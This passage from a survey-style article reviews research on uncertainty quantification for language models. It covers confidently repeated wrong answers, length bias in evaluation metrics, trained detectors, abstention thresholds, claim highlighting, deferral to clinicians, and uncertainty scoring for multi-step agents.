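The most direct test of the objection comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, reworded each question up to 30 ways without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model could access the fact. They reserved a separate label for questions that the model got wrong every time without ever expressing uncertainty. (They call these errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for nearly the opposite, errors that come and go.)

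When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were persistent confident errors. The share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", because the models admitted uncertainty at least once in most of the other cases. The remaining 4% are the closest match in the literature to the Toronto case, although they include any question the model gets wrong every time, even if its wrong answers differ. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, including UQ heads, missed 50% of these errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors on questions that the model could answer under some other wording.

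This confirms the objection, but the less stubborn errors made up 64% of the total. Of every 100 wrong answers, the average detector would miss about 2 persistent confident errors like the Toronto one, and about 23 that another wording could have corrected. Detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the persistent errors. The questions came from general trivia and fact-seeking benchmarks, so the proportions could be quite different in a field with many popular misconceptions or fast-changing facts.

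Farquhar and colleagues also argue that arbitrary errors are a major category. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for a trained detector that could in principle catch consistent errors too. They infer that there cannot be very many consistent errors to catch. But that detector was a simple classifier on one hidden state, so it may have scored lower because it was weak.

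### Ambiguous questions and long answers

An uncertainty score can also reflect ambiguity in the question rather than errors in the answer. Ou and colleagues list ambiguous input among the sources of uncertainty. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might alternate between Tbilisi and Atlanta. The score would then be high even though each answer is right on one reading, and asking which Georgia the user meant would be more useful than abstaining. If the model always says "Atlanta", the score is low even when the user meant the country and so gets the wrong capital.

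Farquhar and colleagues report a real false alarm. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Semantic entropy counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. There is less evidence on the opposite failure, in which a model answers based on one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so. This failure is more dangerous because nothing prompts the user to clarify.

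Answer length is a better-documented problem that affects both uncertainty scores and the tests researchers use to compare them. Sequence probability penalises long answers, and so do some common measures of correctness. ROUGE-L, for example, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Ottawa", the answer "Ottawa" scores 1, but "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong. An uncertainty score that rates the sentence as uncertain because it is long is then counted as having detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

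Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that the choice of correctness measure changes the rankings of UQ methods. They tested eight methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, using seven measures of correctness. Under measures based on word overlap or text similarity, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score did about as well as real UQ methods. When another language model judged correctness, length came last. Language model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 sampled answers. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias in the correctness measure may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in the original LM-Polygraph paper.

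The criticism applies more strongly to Shelmanov's early comparisons than to his later ones. The later LM-Polygraph benchmark used AlignScore, a trained model that was among the measures closest to human judgement, and GPT-4o labelled the claims in the UQ-head experiments. But the choice of measure still matters a great deal. For one dataset of medical questions, Vazhentsev and colleagues report that perplexity has a prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.80 when ROUGE-L measures quality and 0.35 when AlignScore does. Length may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who saw only the ROUGE-L figure would trust the method far too much.

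Several of Shelmanov's colleagues have worked on the bias in the scores. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, can overcorrect, so that longer texts look more certain. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from output length, then use the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A long translation counts as uncertain only if its score is high for its length. In summarization and mathematics, where length is related to quality, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that part of the trend back.

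On translation, the correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18 on average, depending on the quality measure, and that of perplexity by 0.02 to 0.05. The gains on summaries were 0.03 or less. The correction is a sensible way to fix the distortion and takes little compute, but it cannot help with "Toronto", whose uncertainty score is low because the model is confident.

### What trained detectors can recover

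The best reply to the objection is that a model's internal state may indicate uncertainty even when its output looks certain. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This example shows that agreement between samples can hide uncertainty inside the model, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

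In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of about zero, and that these included both right and wrong answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal representation of a question whether its answer would be correct. Among the answers with near-zero entropy, the classifier often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones. Its overall ROC-AUC for Qwen was 0.89, against 0.84 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier did worse, scoring 0.81 against 0.88 for semantic entropy. Combining the two signals generally worked better than using either alone.

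On biomedical questions, a system using Ministral 8B and only the entropy-based scores could not bring its error rate down to 15% without refusing to answer almost everything. Adding the classifier made lower error rates possible. On a harder set of medical questions, however, adding the classifier to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system keep to a chosen error rate. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

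Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among uncertainty-based detectors, those that read internal states were best at catching persistent confident errors, and they caught a larger share of these than of the errors that rewording could correct. The researchers include UQ heads in this group but don't report a separate result for them here.

It is less clear what these detectors have learned. The classifier in the Phillips experiment reads only the question, so it cannot be checking whether "Toronto" is correct. It may have learned that the model often fails on questions about capitals that are not the largest city. That is useful while the questions resemble the training examples, but it is close to the topic memorisation that Shelmanov warned about. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained detector got worse on unfamiliar datasets. UQ heads have more information because they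 also read the answer as the model writes it. Even so, a detector may find no difference between a falsehood and a fact if the model has stored both in the same way.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, which fetches documents relevant to a question, can complement UQ by correcting false answers that a model gives with complete confidence. A system that searches only when the uncertainty score is high saves money but can miss these errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes how one such system skips the search when the model is highly confident in a common misconception, such as a popular misquotation, because its uncertainty is low. A system like this would not search for a source to correct the confident answer "Toronto".

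Searching regardless of the score avoids that problem but does not guarantee a correction. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that brought in external knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent confident errors they detected, while the other groups of methods corrected almost none. A search helps only if it retrieves the missing fact and the model uses it. Even so, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual relation between uncertainty and error reverses on questions about citations, and concludes that checking citations requires an external lookup.

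Shelmanov and his co-authors have sometimes made a stronger case for relying on the model itself. In a paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues, with Shelmanov as last author, they argue that models "inherently contain information about their own knowledge limitations". This is plausible for gaps in a model's knowledge, but a false belief is a different kind of limitation, and a model contains no information that a fact has changed since its training.

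Vashurin and colleagues, a group that includes Panov and Nakov but not Shelmanov, make a more modest argument. They warn that low uncertainty does not always mean an answer is accurate, and recommend their method as one part of a broader reliability strategy. The Toronto case does not contradict this argument. A hospital could use uncertainty scores to find doubtful statements throughout a discharge summary, but it should check every drug dose against a current reference, including doses with low uncertainty scores.

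## Using the scores to abstain, flag claims or call in a person

An uncertainty score changes nothing until a system or a person acts on it. The simplest action is to withhold the answer. Panov writes the rule as

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the answer} & \text{if } U(x, y) < \tau \\ \text{"I don't know"} & \text{if } U(x, y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

where *U*(*x*, *y*) is the uncertainty score for answer *y* to question *x*, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

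### What abstaining costs

In Panov's illustration, a threshold of 0.3 keeps 70% of the answers and raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. For 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Withheld | 135 | 165 | 300 |

The user no longer sees 165 of the 200 errors, but 45% of the withheld answers were right.

These figures are hypothetical and optimistic. At this threshold, withholding answers at random would leave accuracy at 80% and a perfect ranking would raise it to 100%, so the score achieves three quarters of the possible gain. CoCoA, the best method in Panov's own comparison, had a mean prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.446. If it achieved that share of the gain here, accuracy would rise only to about 89%. The user would still see 78 errors, and more than half of the withheld answers would be right. This estimate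 is rough because PRR covers many thresholds.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let a withheld right answer count as one unit of harm and a displayed error as *c* units. Showing everything causes 200*c* units of harm, and using Panov's threshold causes 35*c* + 135. In a trivia game, where *c* might be 1, abstaining cuts the total only from 200 to 170. For drug doses, where *c* might be 50, it cuts the total from 10,000 to 1,885.

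A stricter threshold should be judged by the additional answers it would withhold. If 10 of 100 such answers are wrong, withholding them is worthwhile only if an error is more than nine times as bad as losing a right answer. In general, if an error is *c* times as bad as losing a right answer, a system should withhold an answer when its probability of error is above 1/(1 + *c*). The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests use the same arithmetic. This rule assumes that withholding a wrong answer does no harm, which is too optimistic if the user then turns to a worse source.

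### Turning scores into probabilities

That rule needs a probability of error, and a raw uncertainty score usually isn't one. Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways to convert raw scores into confidence between 0 and 1. Linear scaling stretches the scores to fit the range, and quantile scaling uses each answer's rank. Neither method uses information about whether the answers were right, so a confidence of 0.9 from either doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. The other two methods, the bins and the fitted curve from the discussion of calibration, use a calibration set of answers whose quality is known.

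The curve comes from isotonic regression, which forces expected quality to fall as uncertainty rises. Suppose three equal groups of answers, in order of increasing uncertainty, are 90%, 70% and 75% right. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 72.5%. Vashurin and colleagues use a version that then joins the levels with sloping lines.

For almost every uncertainty method, confidence scores from the bins and the curve matched measured quality better than those from simple scaling. Vashurin and colleagues recommend the curve because it also leaves error ranking intact. The test measured quality with AlignScore, the trained measure of agreement with a reference answer, so a confidence of 0.8 predicts an AlignScore of 0.8, not an 80% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, a doctor would need a curve fitted to answers that someone had marked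 right or wrong.

The calibration and test answers also came from the same datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that a curve or threshold would work on new material. A difference in answer length alone can make a threshold fail. In the benchmark, reference answers average about 4 tokens for trivia and 30 for news summaries. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 4-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a 30-token summary has one of 0.04, so their uncertainty scores (one minus the probability) are 0.34 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.5, set on trivia, would hide the summary even though the model gave every token in both the same probability.

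### Flagging doubtful claims

For longer texts, Panov applies the threshold to each claim and highlights those that reach it. In one example, a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 and in Physics in 1903. The first claim has a confidence of 0.18 and the second 0.82. The chemistry prize came in 1911, so a reader who looks up only the doubtful claim will find the mistake.

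Shelmanov suggested to MBZUAI that highlights would show users what to cross-check. This is a prediction about readers, which the experiments on UQ heads did not test because they measured detectors. Readers might ignore the highlights or check the claim against a bad source. They might also take the absence of a highlight as a guarantee that a claim is true, which would be worse.

Suppose a text makes 100 claims, 30 of them false, and a detector flags 30 claims, 20 of them false. A reader who checks only the flagged claims catches 20 errors and misses 10. Checking 30 claims at random would catch about 9, so the flags help this reader a lot. But an editor who would otherwise have checked 80 claims at random would have caught about 24 errors, and does worse if they rely on the flags and check only those 30.

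Readers who switch to checking only flagged claims gain if the detector's recall, the share of errors it flags, is higher than the share they would have found by themselves. Highlighting may therefore help casual readers most and could do harm in a hospital or a newsroom, where people already check a lot. The errors that remain would also tend to be ones where the model's uncertainty was low. To test this part of the argument, researchers would have to show flags to some readers and not to others, then count the false claims each group accepts, because a high PR-AUC doesn't establish that readers with flags accept fewer.

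### Passing cases to a person

Deferring to a person helps the user more than answering "I don't know", provided that the person does better than the model. The group's main study of deferral in healthcare is *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, by Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), with Shelmanov and Panov as the last two authors. They used classifiers that choose from fixed labels, not large language models that write text. The classifiers predicted deaths from hospital records, assigned the 50 most common diagnosis codes, classified outpatient visits in a large European city, and looked for signs of depression or anxiety in essays, letters and social media posts.

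The study builds on a hybrid method from a 2023 ACL paper on selective classification in ambiguous tasks. A classifier can be unsure because a record fits two diagnoses, or because the record resembles little in its training data. The probability of the top label reflects the first, and the distance between the record's internal representation and those of the training records reflects the second. The 2023 method ranks records on both measures. For familiar records it uses only the ambiguity rank, and for unfamiliar ones it takes a weighted sum of the two ranks. The new version, HUQ-2, squares the ranks so that an extreme value on either measure counts for more.

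On the outpatient records, the older hybrid did best, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is equivalent to dropping cases at random and 1 is perfect. The probability of the top label scored 0.40. Dropping the most uncertain 40% of cases raised accuracy by 15%. On diagnosis codes, HUQ-2 scored 0.34 and the simple probability scored 0.25.

The mental health results were much less stable. The best method scored 0.57 on depression essays but only 0.11 on each of two anxiety datasets, where the margin of error was larger than the score. On one of those two, the simple probability scored −0.29, so using it to choose which cases a doctor reviews would have been worse than choosing at random.

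The diagnosis codes also show how a shared threshold can fail. A system can withhold a single doubtful code instead of the patient's whole record, which greatly improved accuracy. F1, a stricter measure that balances false codes against missed ones, improved when the system withheld 10% of the codes but fell sharply at higher rates. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain that the probabilities for individual codes were poorly calibrated, so a single threshold threw out too many correct codes for some conditions.

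In a diagram of the proposed system, doctors check the most uncertain predictions, but no doctors took part in the experiments. The 15% gain covers only the cases the model kept and doesn't measure what happened to the other 40%.

In Panov's illustration, the model was right on 135 of the 300 withheld answers. If a person gets 80% of those 300 right, the total rises from 800 correct answers out of 1,000 to 905. If the person gets only 45% right, the total stays at 800 and deferral only adds 300 cases of work. A doctor would probably do better than the model, but deferral selects the hard cases, and a record that is ambiguous to a classifier may be ambiguous to a doctor too. The 35 errors among the 700 answers that weren't withheld would reach the patient without review. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods can guarantee high uncertainty for a wrong prediction.

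### From answers to agents

All three actions assume that there is an output to inspect before it does any damage. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may book a flight or change a database along the way. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, object that most research on uncertainty still treats a model as something that receives one question and gives one answer. They write the uncertainty of a whole run of *T* turns as

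$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bigl[\,U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i)\,\bigr]$$

where each term depends on what came before, and an observation is whatever a tool or user sends back. Most existing methods estimate only the term for an action, and only for a single turn. The sum also hides an option that a question-answering system rarely uses. An agent that is unsure of the travel dates can ask for them, so a high score early in a run should often lead to a question instead of a refusal.

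Oh and colleagues tried three simple scores on simulated customer service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi K2.5. The scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a ROC-AUC between 0.47 and 0.69, where random guessing gives 0.5.

A broader test gave similarly uneven results. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Scores based on token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all turns gave a ROC-AUC of 0.73, but using the first turn alone gave 0.23. Across the combinations they tried, 91 of 240 results were worse than guessing. A developer who picked the wrong formula could stop the good runs and let the bad ones through.

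Comparing repeated runs often worked better. One score measures how much the runs overlap in the types of action they use. If one run searches, books and sends a message while another only searches and sends a message, they share two of three types and score 0.67. A related score uses another model to judge whether two runs had the same outcome. It reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5 9B on airline tasks but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where GPT-4o-mini failed so often that the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

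These scores also come too late to prevent harm. Bouchard and Chauhan computed them on finished runs, and the repeated-run scores needed three more complete runs of each task. Repeating a task is easy in a simulation, but an agent using a real booking system could book the same flight four times. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether acting on a score during a run improves the outcome, and they warn that an unvalidated score could give false assurance.

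Scoring each step as it happens would allow a system to stop in time, but good scores for each step do not guarantee a good score for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on each. If the errors are independent, 35% of runs are free of errors. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 90% are. If every run contains exactly one error, none are. The confidence is calibrated at every step in all three cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and measures it on real runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

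### Checking the steps of an argument

The closest Shelmanov's group has come to an answer is a UQ head that scores reasoning steps instead of factual claims. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 8B write about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen itself then labelled each step as right or wrong. Ni and colleagues call the version with Qwen's own labels self-supervised, although Qwen was given the correct final answer while labelling. The head has fewer than 10 million parameters. The main alternatives are process reward models, separate language models that grade each step and can be 810 times larger.

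Ni and colleagues measured how well each method detects wrong steps. They also had the model write 5 or 10 solutions to each problem, scored each solution by its weakest step, and kept the best. "Other tasks" in this table are planning and general questions, which were not in the head's training data.

| Method | PR-AUC: maths | PR-AUC: other tasks | Accuracy: maths | Accuracy: other tasks | Accuracy: all |
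|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.129 | 0.368 | 87.4% | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Sequence probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 88.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| Best large reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 89.2% | 44.8% | 61.5% |
| UQ head, DeepSeek labels | 0.441 | 0.617 | 89.0% | 47.1% | 62.8% |
| UQ head, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 88.5% | 46.5% | 62.3% |

As a detector, the head roughly matches a model hundreds of times its size and does slightly better on unfamiliar tasks. In MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), Shelmanov, by then an assistant professor of practice, explained this by saying that confidence is "more or less universal across domains". The planning results support him, but other trained detectors have failed on summaries and translation, so "universal" is too strong.

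The accuracy columns are less encouraging for the fourth premise. The head is far better than sequence probability at finding wrong steps, but choosing solutions with it gives 62.8% accuracy, against 62.7% with sequence probability. A perfect chooser would have reached 72.1%. On trip planning, taking the solution with the fewest steps gave 23.4%, compared with 17.2% for the head. Better detection did not noticeably improve the answers here, at least when it was used to choose between solutions.

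Scoring steps during generation would matter more for agents, because it could stop a run before the next action. When Ni and colleagues used the head to choose each step as the model wrote, overall accuracy was 49.9%, slightly above the best reward model's 48.8%. Both figures are below the 59.8% for a single ordinary attempt, probably because this experiment used a much higher sampling temperature, which makes the candidate steps more varied and more error-prone. None of these tasks involved tools or users. A head might detect an agent's uncertainty about a booking, but it could not detect that the airline's database returned the wrong price.

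### When the model's internals are out of reach

Most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, as Oh and colleagues point out, let alone the attention weights that a UQ head uses. Users of these models can still sample several answers or ask the model how confident it is.

Scores that need no training can work well with only the model's text. In the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, comparing the meanings of sampled answers gave a PRR of 0.63 on outputs longer than about 210 characters, compared with 0.26 for sequence probability. In their tests of GPT-4o-mini, which used only the text, sampling worked better than stated confidence on trivia and reading questions but worse on multiple-choice exams. The main drawback of sampling is the extra computation.

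Users of closed models lose the trained detector. The companies that run those models could supply it, because a UQ head works alongside the model and the companies would have to share only its score. A hospital that relies on a closed model would therefore depend on its supplier for the training and retraining that UQ heads need.
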